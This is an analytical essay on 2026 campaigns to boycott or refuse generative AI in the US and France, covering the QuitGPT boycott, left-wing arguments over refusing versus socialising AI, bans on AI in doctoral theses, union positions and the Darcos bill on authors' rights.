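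Norms of this kind are easier to establish in a profession than among the general public, because colleagues know one another and can see how the others work. The Association for Human Mathematics has more than a thousand members, some of whom have promised not to use AI in their own research, according to the podcast *Peut-on refuser d'utiliser l’intelligence artificielle ?*. The signatories include Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist. A young mathematician who refuses AI is now in respected company and has much more support than a teenager whose classmates all use ChatGPT.

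### QuitGPT

A large chatbot boycott had already taken place in the United States. QuitGPT began early in 2026, after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* explains that the campaigners later also objected to OpenAI's dealings with federal agencies. At the end of February, OpenAI replaced its rival Anthropic in a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million. Within days, Anthropic's Claude had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*).

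The organisers' count rose from 17,000 pledges in February to more than 2.5 million participants in early March. The larger number includes people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using ChatGPT, or only shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, so it doesn't measure how many customers OpenAI lost. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a 20-dollar monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost 600 million dollars a year, or 1.2% of the revenue it had reached by the end of November, but the actual loss must be much lower.

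App data are more reliable. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower:

- Americans removed ChatGPT from their phones almost four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before (a rise of 295%).
- One-star reviews of ChatGPT rose by 775% that day.
- Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT on 2 March, for the first time.
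- Claude's revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose by 28% on 27 February and by another 25% the next day.

The 295% figure is the most widely quoted of these and the easiest to misread. Lee doesn't say how many people removed the app, so the number could be small even after roughly quadrupling. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still sixty times as large as Claude's.

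Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, according to card records from about 28 million American consumers described in EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. The steepest growth came from late January through February, mostly before OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, though Anthropic's own public dispute with the Pentagon was already in the news by then. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic Says Claude Paid Subscriptions Have More Than Doubled in 2026* (2026) also mentions Super Bowl advertisements that made fun of ChatGPT, and several new products. These data don't show how many of the new subscribers came because of the boycott.

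In March, The Algorithmic Bridge described ChatGPT as losing subscribers and market share, and asked how many people would have to quit before OpenAI's revenue suffered (*How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*). Any loss of subscribers was temporary. By December, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). That total includes business plans, while February's figure of 50 million covers only individual subscribers. Adding 9 million paying business users (DoNews, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*) brings the February total to about 59 million, which means paid use grew by roughly 70% in nine months. QuitGPT may have slowed this growth, but it clearly didn't stop it.

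ChatGPT's reputation may have suffered more than its sales. In Zou's June survey, 59% of the people who ranked both firms' assistants trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, compared with 25% for Gemini and 7% for Claude. The survey has no earlier round, so Claude's lead in trust may predate the boycott.

A French boycott would not show up in worldwide totals, since a million departures would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. French figures would be more informative, but the June column came out shortly before the school holidays, when pupils and students have less need of chatbots, so a fall in July would prove very little. A fair test would compare usage in autumn 2026 with autumn 2025, both in France and in neighbouring countries where nobody had published a call to boycott AI.

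### Changing chatbots or giving them up

Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that QuitGPT asked people to cancel their subscriptions, delete the app and move to another chatbot. A Guardian column supporting QuitGPT gave the same advice. The excerpt in Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) argues that great boycotts succeeded because anyone could easily buy a different coffee or beer.

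Changing chatbots is nearly as easy. Many people already use two or three, according to the survey *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). Of the 14 respondents who had made Claude their main assistant, 11 had switched from ChatGPT. Claude had also recently gained a way to import what another chatbot had stored about its user. The June signatories asked for a much larger sacrifice, because their supporters would have to do without the tool, with no similar product to replace it.

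The two kinds of boycott also give firms different incentives. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic because of a Pentagon contract, OpenAI loses business to a competitor, and both firms learn that such contracts can affect sales. In a boycott of all chatbots, no firm gains by behaving better than the others, because even a company that started paying authors would still be boycotted.

This is a good reason to prefer a boycott of one firm when the complaint is about that firm. The sociologist Boullier, in *Bannir les IA voyous* (Ban rogue AIs), objects that general talk about AI neglects particular systems and the companies behind them. But most of the June signatories' worries concern chatbots in general. A pupil who gets Claude to write an essay learns no more than one who uses ChatGPT, and switching between them saves little or no electricity, so QuitGPT could have fully succeeded without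 solving either problem.

In September the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a boycott as broad as the French one, for different reasons. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that language models are too unreliable to be trusted with growing power over the world, and that neither the AI firms nor the American government has a serious plan for the risks. He considers a boycott a last resort and would end it once the leading firms had reformed. He also wants to pause AI that people cannot trust until better technical and political answers exist. People would disagree about when an AI system is trustworthy enough, but firms would at least know what to work on, whereas the June signatories linked their boycott to future laws, which AI firms cannot pass.

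### Refusing anyway

Supporters of refusal can answer Clubic's objection by saying that giving up AI is worthwhile even if OpenAI never notices. This answer is most convincing when the worry is about young people's thinking, since a student who goes back to writing essays alone gets the practice whatever happens to OpenAI's revenue. But it justifies giving up only the harmful uses. Asking a chatbot for train times replaces little thinking, and someone who uses it as a patient tutor may learn less without it.

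Other people refuse because they don't want to take part in something they consider wrong. David Durman, a University of Kentucky employee and committed humanist, obtained permission not to use AI tools at work. According to *Peut-on refuser d'utiliser l’intelligence artificielle ?*, he believes that handing his thinking and decisions to a machine conflicts with human dignity and personal responsibility. The university agreed under American rules that protect certain religious and non-religious convictions, so other employees did not gain a general right to refuse. Durman's objection doesn't depend on the market, since it would still apply if AI were free, clean and publicly owned.

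Erin Maus, a software engineer in North Carolina, obtained a similar exemption on religious, ethical and environmental grounds. The environmental reason depends more on results than the other two, and one engineer's abstention saves very little electricity. It still makes sense if Maus doesn't want to contribute to the damage at all. But that reasoning applies to everything a person does. A motorist who gives up chatbots but keeps driving, which uses far more energy, probably has some other reason.

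Even Labourdette, who thinks conscientious objection leads nowhere, calls it healthy in its intention, because objectors show they disagree with the direction AI is taking. One way to tell an objector from a boycotter is to imagine that AI firms paid every author fairly and used only spare clean electricity. People who would then go back to ChatGPT were boycotting it, and should care whether the boycott works. Most of the June signatories seem to be boycotters, since they wanted new laws and addressed the whole country.

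In the basic example, each person who leaves costs OpenAI an average of 12 euros a year. That is a tiny amount, but leaving is no more irrational than casting one vote among millions. To have an effect, the boycotters need a great many people to join them, or enough publicity to influence politicians. Some of their allies on the left thought that even then the boycott would fail without collective ownership of AI.

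## Summer 2026: the left divides over refusing AI or taking it over

The French left was arguing about machines long before the calls to boycott chatbots. In January 2026, the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji reviewed that argument in Socialter's *La gauche face à l'IA*. In her account, the left has long alternated between enthusiasm for technology and fierce hostility to it, and is now stuck in confused ambivalence.

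She begins her account of the enthusiasts with the Russian "cosmists" of the late 19th century, who expected technical progress to bring about socialism. Alexander Bogdanov imagined a fully automated, classless economy in his novel *Red Star* (1908). In the 2010s Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams revived the hope in *Inventing the Future*, where they urged the left to demand full automation and a basic income.

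The hostile camp includes followers of Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, some of whom want to "unplug" society altogether. In *Contre l'alternumérisme*, Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep reject the idea that reform could produce a kinder digital technology. Hadjadji also quotes the anonymous *L'Insurrection qui vient* (The Coming Insurrection, 2007), which says that the future has no future.

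Both camps can quote Karl Marx. In the "Fragment on Machines", from notes of 1857–58, Marx wrote that machinery lets employers save labour, and that it could also give workers free time, but only if they escaped capitalist production.

The researcher Irénée Régnauld told Hadjadji that people who treat technology as a single block can only reject all of it, so they never discuss which uses a community might choose. He also rejects the pressure to adopt AI. In *La sommation technologique* (Regnauld, 2026), he describes US Vice President J.D. Vance's speech at the February 2025 Paris summit as a summons to fall into line, starting with Europe's digital rules.

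### Godin: the state would want more of it

Romaric Godin, a journalist at the news site Mediapart, made the case for refusal on his blog on 3 August. As quoted by Guillaud (2026), in *La gauche doit-elle céder au chant de l’IA générative ?*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Generative AI serves capital. Investors chose to fund it instead of other technologies that might have met human needs better.
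2. Late capitalism depends on denying its economic, human and ecological crises, and generative AI is the tool for organising that denial.
3. A state that took control of AI today would put it at the service of a capitalist society, like a raw material. It would therefore try to make AI abundant, with little interest in restraint.
4. Public control would change the balance of power among capitalists, but capital would remain at the centre of society.

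Godin concludes that the left will gain nothing from generative AI. He adds that the left has kept losing since it gave up fighting alienation (workers' loss of control over their work and what they make) and began welcoming capital's innovations as progress.

French history partly supports the third premise. The state nationalised electricity in 1946, and from the 1970s its company, EDF, built nuclear stations and encouraged people to heat their homes with electricity. Public ownership produced abundance, but it also meant that households in remote villages were charged the same tariff as Parisians, which a private company would have had little reason to offer. A change of owner can therefore matter a good deal to users even if the economy remains capitalist.

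The second premise is much weaker because it attributes a purpose to the technology without showing that anyone had it. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, largely to improve machine translation. Google had commercial reasons for this, but it is very unlikely that it also wanted to organise the denial of ecological crisis. Governments and companies may now use AI to postpone hard decisions, for instance by promising that it will solve climate change. That would be an objection to the promise, but it doesn't settle what else the software could do.

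### Tanuro: collective ownership is not enough

Daniel Tanuro, a Belgian ecosocialist (a socialist who thinks the economy must shrink to fit ecological limits), reached a similar position by different reasoning. International Viewpoint published his 32 short *Theses for an ecosocialist critique of artificial intelligence* (2026) in English in May.

Tanuro starts from Marx's account of the factory, where a machine absorbs the know-how of skilled workers, who then become its accessories and face their own past labour as a "hostile force". He thinks AI extends this process to offices, services and creative work, and lets employers time and punish workers remotely. Only a few monopolies can afford the infrastructure, so their owners decide what AI is for. AI also consumes large amounts of minerals, water and energy, and a change of owners would not by itself reduce that consumption. He concludes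 that replacing capitalist property with collective ownership "would not be enough".

His remedy has more parts than a boycott:

- Governments would stop new data centres until they had a full ecological and social strategy, including a precise plan to cut emissions.
- Scientific procedures would replace corporate control of AI research.
- The law would ban AI in artistic and literary creation, in the army and in the police.
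- Unions could veto the introduction of AI at work, and working hours would fall without loss of pay.

Tanuro therefore rejects AI less completely than his tone suggests. He thinks "other AIs" in a non-capitalist world could take over tedious tasks in education, health and the care of ecosystems. He also wants public authorities to offer free messaging, data storage and social networks, and to develop AI separately for each field. He comes closest to calling for personal abstention when he asks left-wing groups to keep smartphones out of their meetings and return to printed publications.

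Tanuro maintains that neural networks will never be able to tell truth from falsehood, whatever the economic system. This contradicts one of his own examples of useful AI, programs that detect cancer, which are usually neural networks too. If his claim is right, these programs are as unreliable in a public hospital as in a private one. But if specialised networks can be reliable enough for a doctor to use, the limit is not in the technology itself. His related claim that AI can only project what dominated the past is also hard to defend now that models have produced new mathematical proofs.

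Tanuro's economic argument is also somewhat inconsistent. He cites forecasts that AI will raise productivity by only 0.07% to 0.7% a year for ten years, yet expects it to destroy jobs that nothing will replace. Software that adds so little to output per worker can't replace many workers. He could reply that employers will cut staff anyway and push the remaining workers harder, since he thinks AI makes work more intense.

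Some of his environmental figures are wrong. He says American data centres consumed 17 billion litres of water in 2023, but the usual estimate is 17 billion gallons, almost four times as much. He also says that extracting the rare earths AI needs produces 13 billion tonnes of waste a year. The world produces about 400,000 tonnes of rare earths a year for all purposes, so each tonne would have to leave more than 30,000 tonnes of waste. The figure people usually quote is about 2,000 tonnes per tonne.

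### Bruyère: hoping for a crash

The economist Mireille Bruyère wants people to oppose generative AI "par tous les moyens" (by all means), and thinks its weak point is its finances. In her column for Politis, *L’intelligence artificielle générative, entre prédation et effondrement* (2026), she writes that leading AI laboratories have promised to pay 1,400 billion dollars for computing power before 2032. Their combined revenue for 2026 is at most 130 billion. Spread over five years, the payments come to 280 billion a year, so revenue would have to more than double just to cover them.

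Bruyère compares AI infrastructure, which absorbs 3.68% of national income between 2025 and 2032, with the American railways, which absorbed 2.24% between 1870 and 1890. Earlier bubbles burst but left technologies that raised productivity, which helped employers pay higher wages without lowering profits. She doubts that AI can repeat this in an economy that has had little productivity growth for decades. In her view, AI firms must therefore take their profits from other industries or collapse, and she hopes they collapse.

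But the trains kept running after the railway companies went bankrupt. A crash would ruin investors and slow construction, and then somebody would buy the data centres cheaply. The buyer could be Microsoft, but it could also be a government, so the crash that Bruyère hopes for might be the best opportunity for people who want to socialise AI.

### Pompougnac: a force made by everyone

The editorial "Faut-il arrêter l'IA… ou la socialiser ?" (Should we stop AI… or socialise it?) makes the case for taking AI over. It appeared on 25 September in L'Insoumission, an outlet close to LFI, and in the communist outlet Nos Révolutions. L'Insoumission credits it to its own Nadim Fevrier, but Nos Révolutions names Hugo Pompougnac as the author.

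Pompougnac starts from the premises that language models contain vast parts of humanity's intellectual heritage and that they help with most of the intellectual work a person does in a day, from the tedious to the creative. They also make knowledge easier to reach, because people can ask questions in ordinary French, Italian or Arabic without knowing code or professional jargon. He borrows from Marx the idea that general social knowledge has become a direct productive force, and compares its availability to that of metal or fire. If he is right, stopping AI would deprive people of something valuable that they made collectively, and the sensible demand is to share control of it.

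Tanuro bases his "hostile force" on the same notes by Marx. He uses the part about machinery dominating workers, while Pompougnac uses the part about shared knowledge. Marx meant both and thought the outcome depended on who controlled production, so quoting him doesn't settle the dispute.

The June signatories could accept Pompougnac's first premise and draw a different conclusion. Calling Annie Ernaux's books humanity's heritage makes it easier to forget that she wrote them and might want to be asked. A public body that trained a model on her novels without permission would have taken them just as a private one did. Tanuro sees this problem and wants the authorities to crack down on data piracy.

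Pompougnac also dismisses the warnings of catastrophe that several Silicon Valley leaders had issued in the preceding weeks. He recalls Elon Musk's 2023 letter and points out that no catastrophe has followed. But the harmlessness of the 2023 models is weak evidence that much more capable ones are safe. Public ownership wouldn't remove this danger, because a publicly owned system could also fail or escape control.

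### What would the public own?

"Socialising AI" can mean taking over the data centres and chips, the trained models, the data, or the companies. France can't socialise all of them. Its parliament cannot nationalise OpenAI in San Francisco, and American courts would not hand over the company's models.

The state could nationalise Mistral. Investors valued the company at 11.7 billion euros in September 2025, and the constitution requires fair compensation, so the purchase would have cost more than four times what the state has set aside for AI in its France 2030 plan. Many of Mistral's engineers could also leave for better-paid jobs abroad. It would be cheaper to build public data centres and run models that anyone can download. The university federation IlaaS already does something like this on a small scale.

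A data centre's location doesn't determine who controls it. In *Vertiges de l'IA*, an editorial for the journal *L'Économie politique*, Alves Da Costa, Péron and Welgryn point out that American companies build or help to build most French projects. Under the American Cloud Act, US authorities can demand data that an American company holds, even on a server in France. A ministry that owned its data centre could therefore still expose its files to US authorities by hiring an American firm to run the computers.

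The owner might be the state, but Tanuro also mentions regional and local authorities. On the last day of the Paris summit, the philosopher Anne Alombert asked in *L’intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (Alombert, 2025) whether people could instead produce AI collectively, to escape opaque private firms. Wikipedia is the obvious precedent, since its volunteers write the encyclopedia and own it in common. But a volunteer can write an article in a few hours on a laptop, while training a large model takes thousands of expensive chips running together, so volunteers would still depend on somebody with a lot of money.

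Deciding what AI should be used for is the hardest part, because supporters of public ownership can disagree about every use. Tanuro would allow AI in hospitals but not for writing novels, while Pompougnac considers it useful for some creative tasks. A public owner would have to choose between these positions, and many voters would probably want to keep what ChatGPT already gives them.

### Lordon: capitalism turns on its friends

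Frédéric Lordon, an economist and philosopher of the radical left, is more interested in how AI will affect French politics than in what to do with it. He published his essay on 2 March on a blog hosted by Le Monde diplomatique, and the review À contretemps republished it in June under the title *Marx va avoir raison* (Marx is going to be right).

Marx expected capitalism to create its own enemy by gathering workers in factories, where they could talk and organise. Lordon thinks that this prediction failed, because of repression, mass consumption and, later, the dispersal of the factories. He predicts that AI will produce a new version of it:

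1. AI will soon make large parts of the "creative" middle class dispensable, including programmers, lawyers, financial analysts, consultants and journalists, and then probably screenwriters, translators and prize-winning novelists.
2. Companies dominated by finance will rush to cut these jobs, because the savings are enormous.
3. Capitalism will thereby destroy its own "support bloc", a minority whose access to the media makes it look like a majority.
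4. These people will not organise on their own, because they are isolated and used to competing.

Lordon doesn't predict a revolution or give a date. He calls the educated middle class political vegetables, though he concedes that one should probably not address them like that. He thinks an organisation will have to go and talk to them, and that LFI is the best placed because it comes largely from that class and already speaks its language.

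His evidence that the jobs will disappear is weak. He relies on a viral essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, and on a programmer who expected some code to take a day and a half and got it from an AI in ninety seconds. In American payroll data, the losses so far are less dramatic and fall mostly on beginners. If this continues, established managers will keep their jobs while their children struggle to get a first one. That could still turn a class against the system, but more slowly, and perhaps because parents are angry on their children's behalf.

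People who have recently become dispensable would not necessarily move left either. A lawyer who has lost status may blame immigrants, Brussels or taxes. Lordon gives reasons why LFI could reach such people, but none why it would reach them before the far right does.

The June column tests Lordon's argument, because the writers, artists and lawyers who signed it belong to the class he describes. He thought this class incapable of collective action beyond team-building exercises and after-work drinks. Three months later, about 150 of its members acted together without waiting to lose their jobs. But signing a column takes little organisation, and they asked people to give up a product, which is far less than the break with capitalism that Lordon wants.

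If Lordon is right, the crash that Bruyère hopes for is also less likely. If AI replaces expensive professionals, employers can pay AI firms out of the salaries they save, which would be one way for those firms to take their profits from other industries. AI firms might still collapse if competition forced them to sell very useful software too cheaply.

### Can a technology outlive the interests behind it?

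Godin and Pompougnac disagree mainly about whether the interests that built generative AI are permanently part of it. Godin says it is not a simple tool that the left could easily repurpose, much as Carbou argued about universities. Pompougnac compares it to metal and fire, which implies that it can serve almost anyone.

Fire is a poor comparison because companies design chatbots. They choose how long the answers are, how much the chatbot flatters people and whether it gives pupils the answers to their homework. The Turkish school experiment shows that these choices matter, because teachers avoided the harm to learning by redesigning how the same commercial model answered.

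The history of Taylorism supports the opposite conclusion. Frederick Taylor broke factory work into small timed movements so that managers could control it, and Socialter sees today's management by algorithm as a continuation of this. In 1918 Lenin urged Soviet Russia to study and adopt Taylor's methods. The factories had a new owner, but workers were still timed, because the method itself takes decisions away from the person doing the work.

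Whether the interests can be removed therefore depends on the harm in question:

| Complaint about generative AI | Would public ownership alone change it? |
|---|---|
| A few firms take the profits | Yes |
| Chatbots please users to keep them coming back | Probably, if the public operator isn't judged by how much people use it |
| Firms copied authors' work without consent | No, unless the new owner pays authors or trains new models |
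| Employers use AI to control or replace staff | No, unless workers also gain a say over its use |
| AI consumes electricity, water and metals | No, unless the owner also limits its size or use |

Those who refuse AI are right about the last row, and most socialists who want to own AI would also have to accept some limits on it. Godin's best reply to these socialists is that the current French state is already one of AI's keenest promoters. Ministers are paying to spread it through the administration, so giving them more control might lead to more AI.

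Supporters of socialisation can answer that if the left stays away from AI, private firms will keep the models, the data centres and the power to set the terms, and millions of people will keep using chatbots. Godin has no obvious way to reach those users. Tanuro's moratorium would do more than personal abstention, but the left would have to win state power to impose it, and with that power it could also impose conditions on public AI.

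Alves Da Costa and colleagues take a middle position that is probably more practical. They would ask what place society wants AI to have before deciding how many gigawatts to install, then steer investment towards smaller and better controlled models. In health, for example, they want AI that improves medicine without widening inequalities. This approach avoids Godin's objection about abundance if the public body in charge can resist the demand for bigger models.

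### What the parties want

LFI doesn't want to stop AI, and its position is closer to Bogdanov's than to Ellul's. Mélenchon's programme for the 2027 presidential election, *L'Avenir en commun*, has a chapter called "Démocratiser la révolution numérique" (Democratising the digital revolution). *Le goût du futur*, the introduction to that part of the programme, presents digital technology as one of humanity's new frontiers, alongside the sea, space and health, and promises more science, freed from a deadly obsession with profit.

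According to Laurent (2026), in *Présidentielle 2027 : LFI détaille son programme pour « démocratiser la révolution numérique »*, LFI's chapter has three groups of proposals: to make digital technology a common good, to guarantee French sovereignty over it, and to regulate AI so that it serves human progress. The first is close to socialisation, but the third is ordinary regulation. Hadjadji (2026), in *Mélenchon et l’IA*, had already asked in September whether Mélenchon's wish to "encadrer et réguler" (supervise and regulate) the AI industry fell short of the break he promises elsewhere. By Godin's standard it does fall short, since even a well-regulated industry would keep capital at the centre.

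In the title of his rebuttal, Carbon calls Ernaux a follower of Mélenchon, but she asked the public to boycott a technology that Mélenchon's programme proposes to use.

François Ruffin, a former LFI member of parliament who is running his own presidential campaign, focuses on data centres. In Nous Président !'s *Plan DATA CENTERS* (2026), his campaign accepts that France needs computing capacity for its researchers, administration and companies. It objects that the state gives foreign investors faster grid connections, favourable electricity prices and a lower electricity tax while asking nothing in return. It also objects that local councils learn of projects too late to influence them. Most of the value goes to the United States. Ruffin's complaint is about who gains, so he would have little reason to oppose a modest French centre that local people had agreed to.

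The Socialists' leader, Olivier Faure, took part in a debate on AI among the main parties in Marseille in September. He proposed international scientific expertise on AI, modelled on the work on climate, according to Regards' *IA : le débat ne fait que commencer*. The United Nations had already created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, so Faure would need to explain what powers or money he would add. Raphaël Glucksmann, a centre-left member of the European Parliament, is keener on the technology. According to Regards' *GAFAM ou pas, l’IA ne pousse pas dans les nuages*, he doesn't want Europe to miss the AI revolution, and his plans and Mélenchon's would both require data centres.

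Among the Greens, the MEP David Cormand sounds the most alarmed. Poussart (2026), in *IA : « il y a un risque existentiel pour notre civilisation »*, reports that he warned of an existential risk to civilisation and democracy in a television debate in October. Pompougnac had mocked that kind of language two weeks earlier. Cormand was speaking for himself, however, and his colleague Voynet's question to the government about Ebra concerned jobs and journalism.

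The Communists also seem concerned about employment, judging by L'Humanité, the daily historically tied to the party. In November 2025, according to Socialter, it called AI a Trojan horse against jobs and a pretext for destroying hundreds of thousands of them. If employers are using AI as a pretext, the remedy would be to stop the redundancies rather than boycott the software. The Communist senator Alexandre Basquin signed the June column, but his signature doesn't commit his party.

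No party appears to have endorsed the boycott. In Marseille the main parties agreed that France can't do without AI and must invest in it and train people to use it. The left and right disagreed over whether to regulate more or leave entrepreneurs to work.

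## Autumn 2026: from personal refusal to rules

On Monday 23 November 2026, the French press reported two new campaigns over generative AI. Several hundred scientists wanted doctoral schools to ban it from the writing of theses, and cultural organisations opened a public consultation on protecting human work. Four days earlier, members of the National Assembly had run out of time to debate a bill that would help authors sue AI firms. The campaigners wanted institutions to adopt rules that would also bind people who like the technology. Neither the campaigns nor the bill depended on persuading people to give up ChatGPT at home.

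### Keeping chatbots out of theses

The scientists published their call on the news site Mediapart. La Relève et La Peste puts the number of signatories at "plusieurs centaines" (several hundred). That is far fewer than the 3,400 people who had signed the declaration of conscientious objection, but the declaration had been open for signature for months, and schoolteachers could also sign it.

The signatories want doctoral schools, the university bodies that oversee doctoral training, to ban generative AI in thesis writing. They mainly argue that a doctorate should teach research skills, and that students don't learn to build an argument if a chatbot does it for them. They add the familiar complaints about pirated works, data centres, click workers, bias and jobs, and accuse the heads of the large technology firms of pursuing an anti-democratic project.

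They also describe damage to research itself. People submit more and more papers, some written or reviewed by AI, with shaky arguments and references that don't exist. In September, Boero (2026) reported in *Le CNRS alerte sur l'IA générative* that the CNRS, France's largest research organisation, was also alarmed by a flood of AI-assisted studies and a series of retractions. Some published papers still contained phrases such as "En tant qu'IA" (As an AI).

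The argument about skills best supports a rule on theses, because it applies to doctoral students in particular. The experiments on learning give it some support, although none has lasted the three or more years of a doctorate. The other complaints would justify refusing AI anywhere, and theses account for a small part of its use.

A ban on AI-assisted writing doesn't quite fit the argument about skills. A mathematics student could get a proof from a chatbot and comply with the rule by writing it up by hand, while a foreign student who did all the research alone could break it by having a chatbot correct the French. La Relève et La Peste mentions no exceptions for spelling, translation or disability. The signatories would probably have to allow some of these and say more about the research behind the text.

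Enforcement would be easier for a doctoral thesis than for most writing, because a supervisor follows the work for years and the student must defend it orally before a jury. Since 2023, new doctors in France have also sworn an oath of scientific integrity. These checks wouldn't reliably catch a student who had a chatbot polish a chapter, but a student who couldn't explain the argument would probably be found out.

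### Charters, declarations and the label

No French doctoral school appears to have adopted the ban by early December. Universities had mostly been writing rules for using AI. The charter of Université Paris Cité (2026), dated 16 June, explains how the systems work, and the university will revise it regularly. The heads of France's medical schools drew up a national charter for the "reasoned use" of generative AI in research and academic writing by health students, which Annweiler, Hazzan and colleagues (2026) published in May in *Usage raisonné de l'intelligence artificielle générative*.

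Since the winter 2026 term, Université Laval in Quebec has required every thesis to include a foreword in which the student declares any use of generative AI, or declares that there was none. Under its *Déclaration obligatoire sur l'utilisation de l'IA générative*, the university delays the initial submission of a thesis that lacks the declaration. Compulsory disclosure is much easier to apply than a ban and gives students less reason to lie. But it doesn't protect the skills the French scientists care about, since a student could admit to heavy use and still get the degree, unless the jury objects.

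Laval's rule also gives people who work without AI a standard place to say so, which is part of what Scientifiques en rébellion wanted from the "Sans-IAg" label. In France the label has stayed voluntary. The Lyon mathematicians adopted it for their first-year courses in September, but no ministry or certifying body seems to have done so.

Researchers elsewhere preferred a pledge to a rule. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics pledged not to use AI or work for AI companies, according to Developpez.com's *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*. They were reacting to OpenAI's release of so many results at once that mathematicians struggled to absorb them. Established researchers can work more slowly without much risk, but a doctoral student who abstains alone may lose a job to someone who uses AI. This is a fair argument for a rule that applies to everyone.

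### The researchers' union: as little AI as possible

SNCS-FSU, a union of researchers in public bodies such as the CNRS, prepared a position that is more detailed and less absolute than the call on theses. *Intelligence artificielle et recherche scientifique* (Belorgey, Gauron and colleagues, 2026) sets out the draft written for the union's national council of 24 to 26 June, and the council may have changed it.

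The draft advises researchers to use AI "le moins possible" (as little as possible), to preserve their ability to think and limit environmental damage. It accepts that AI is useful for code, translation, medical images and the huge datasets of particle physics. Researchers should ask it only questions whose answers they can judge, check everything, and state what they used it for. The union's staff and activists would limit themselves to word processing and spelling and grammar checkers.

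Its demands on employers are stricter:

- No AI should take part in assessing researchers, even to summarise an application.
- Universities should assess students mainly through supervised exams.
- Employers should negotiate with unions before they encourage staff to use AI, and share the productivity gains.
- The providers of language models should pay a carbon tax on the energy they use.

The ban on AI in assessment addresses a real problem. A funding body could use AI to write a call for projects, applicants could use it to write their proposals, and reviewers could use it to rank them. Belorgey and colleagues expect whoever has the most computing power to win. They report that Inserm, the national medical research institute, already offers AI tools to support assessment and recruitment.

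The draft also describes a case that raises issues beyond whether to abstain. The CNRS has given its staff Emmy, an assistant based on Mistral's, and forbids them to use other language models for work. The draft calls Emmy an improvement on American tools, but objects that management introduced it without consulting the staff health and safety committee, and that it still seems to run on Mistral's servers.

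Some of the draft's evidence is weak. It cites projections that 5 million French jobs will disappear by 2030, but the study it refers to maps exposure to AI, not job losses. The draft also tells of a master's student who had a chatbot spell-check a dissertation and later found that someone else had published all of it in another language. A note beside the story reads "en attente de précisions" (awaiting details).

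Carbon's criticism of the boycott applies much better to SNCS-FSU, whose draft expressly invokes the precautionary principle. Belorgey and colleagues acknowledge that the principle comes from environmental law, but apply it to AI in general on the grounds that there is serious doubt about the danger. Article 5 of the Environment Charter doesn't extend it that far. The extension is debatable as a political principle, but a court would be unlikely to accept it for exam marking or recruitment.

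Civil servants face the same dispute over who decides. Talks on a framework agreement for AI in the civil service opened on 18 June, the day Le Monde published the call for a boycott. In its *Déclaration liminaire* (2026), the CGT, one of France's largest union confederations, complained that the government had announced the general release of several AI tools two days before the talks. It argued that deploying tools first, training people next and negotiating last is not dialogue.

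### What the Darcos bill would change

The bill on authors' rights is named after Laure Darcos, a centre-right senator. Its single article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), applies to civil cases. The court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some sign from the system's development, deployment or output made this "vraisemblable" (plausible). The provider could then prove otherwise.

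Suppose a novelist published a book in 2015 that sold a few thousand copies. The novelist gives a chatbot a paragraph from chapter nine, and the chatbot continues with the next two hundred words almost exactly as printed.

The novelist can already sue over those two hundred words. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced German song lyrics. But it is much harder to prove that the firm copied the whole book to train its model, because only the firm has the training data. American claimants can demand a good deal of internal evidence before trial, and French procedure offers nothing as broad. Under the bill, the case would go roughly like this:

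1. The novelist proves ownership of the rights and gives the court a dated record of the exchange.
2. The judge decides whether it makes the use of the book plausible. A long passage from an obscure chapter is good evidence. A famous opening line isn't, because the chatbot could have got it from reviews.
3. If the judge is satisfied, the firm has to show that it did not use the book, for instance by letting an expert search its training data.
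4. If the firm fails, the court treats the use as proved.

The presumption covers only whether the firm used the novelist's work, so the firm can still argue that the use was legal. A 2019 European directive lets firms copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them and the rights holder has not opted out. The novelist might therefore lose if the publisher never opted out and the firm had lawful access to a copy. That defence would be harder to make if the copy came from a pirate site.

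The presumption would make the most difference when a chatbot can describe a novel in detail but doesn't reproduce any of its text, since the novelist then has no copied passage to sue over. Those cases are also the most doubtful, because a good plot summary might be based on a reader's blog instead of the book.

### Authors, firms and the burden of proof

The authors' societies argue that the burden of proof has become impossible to meet and that the law should lighten it. In its April appeal, La Scam asked how anyone could show that a particular work is among billions of pieces of data when the firms refuse access. It cited admissions by technology companies and the first settlements in the United States. In the best-known settlement, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

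La Scam describes the trigger as "indices sérieux" (serious signs), but the bill, as Journal du Net quotes it, requires only one sign that makes the use plausible. That seems a lower threshold. Judges would have to decide how much lower, and AI firms have some reason to worry about that decision.

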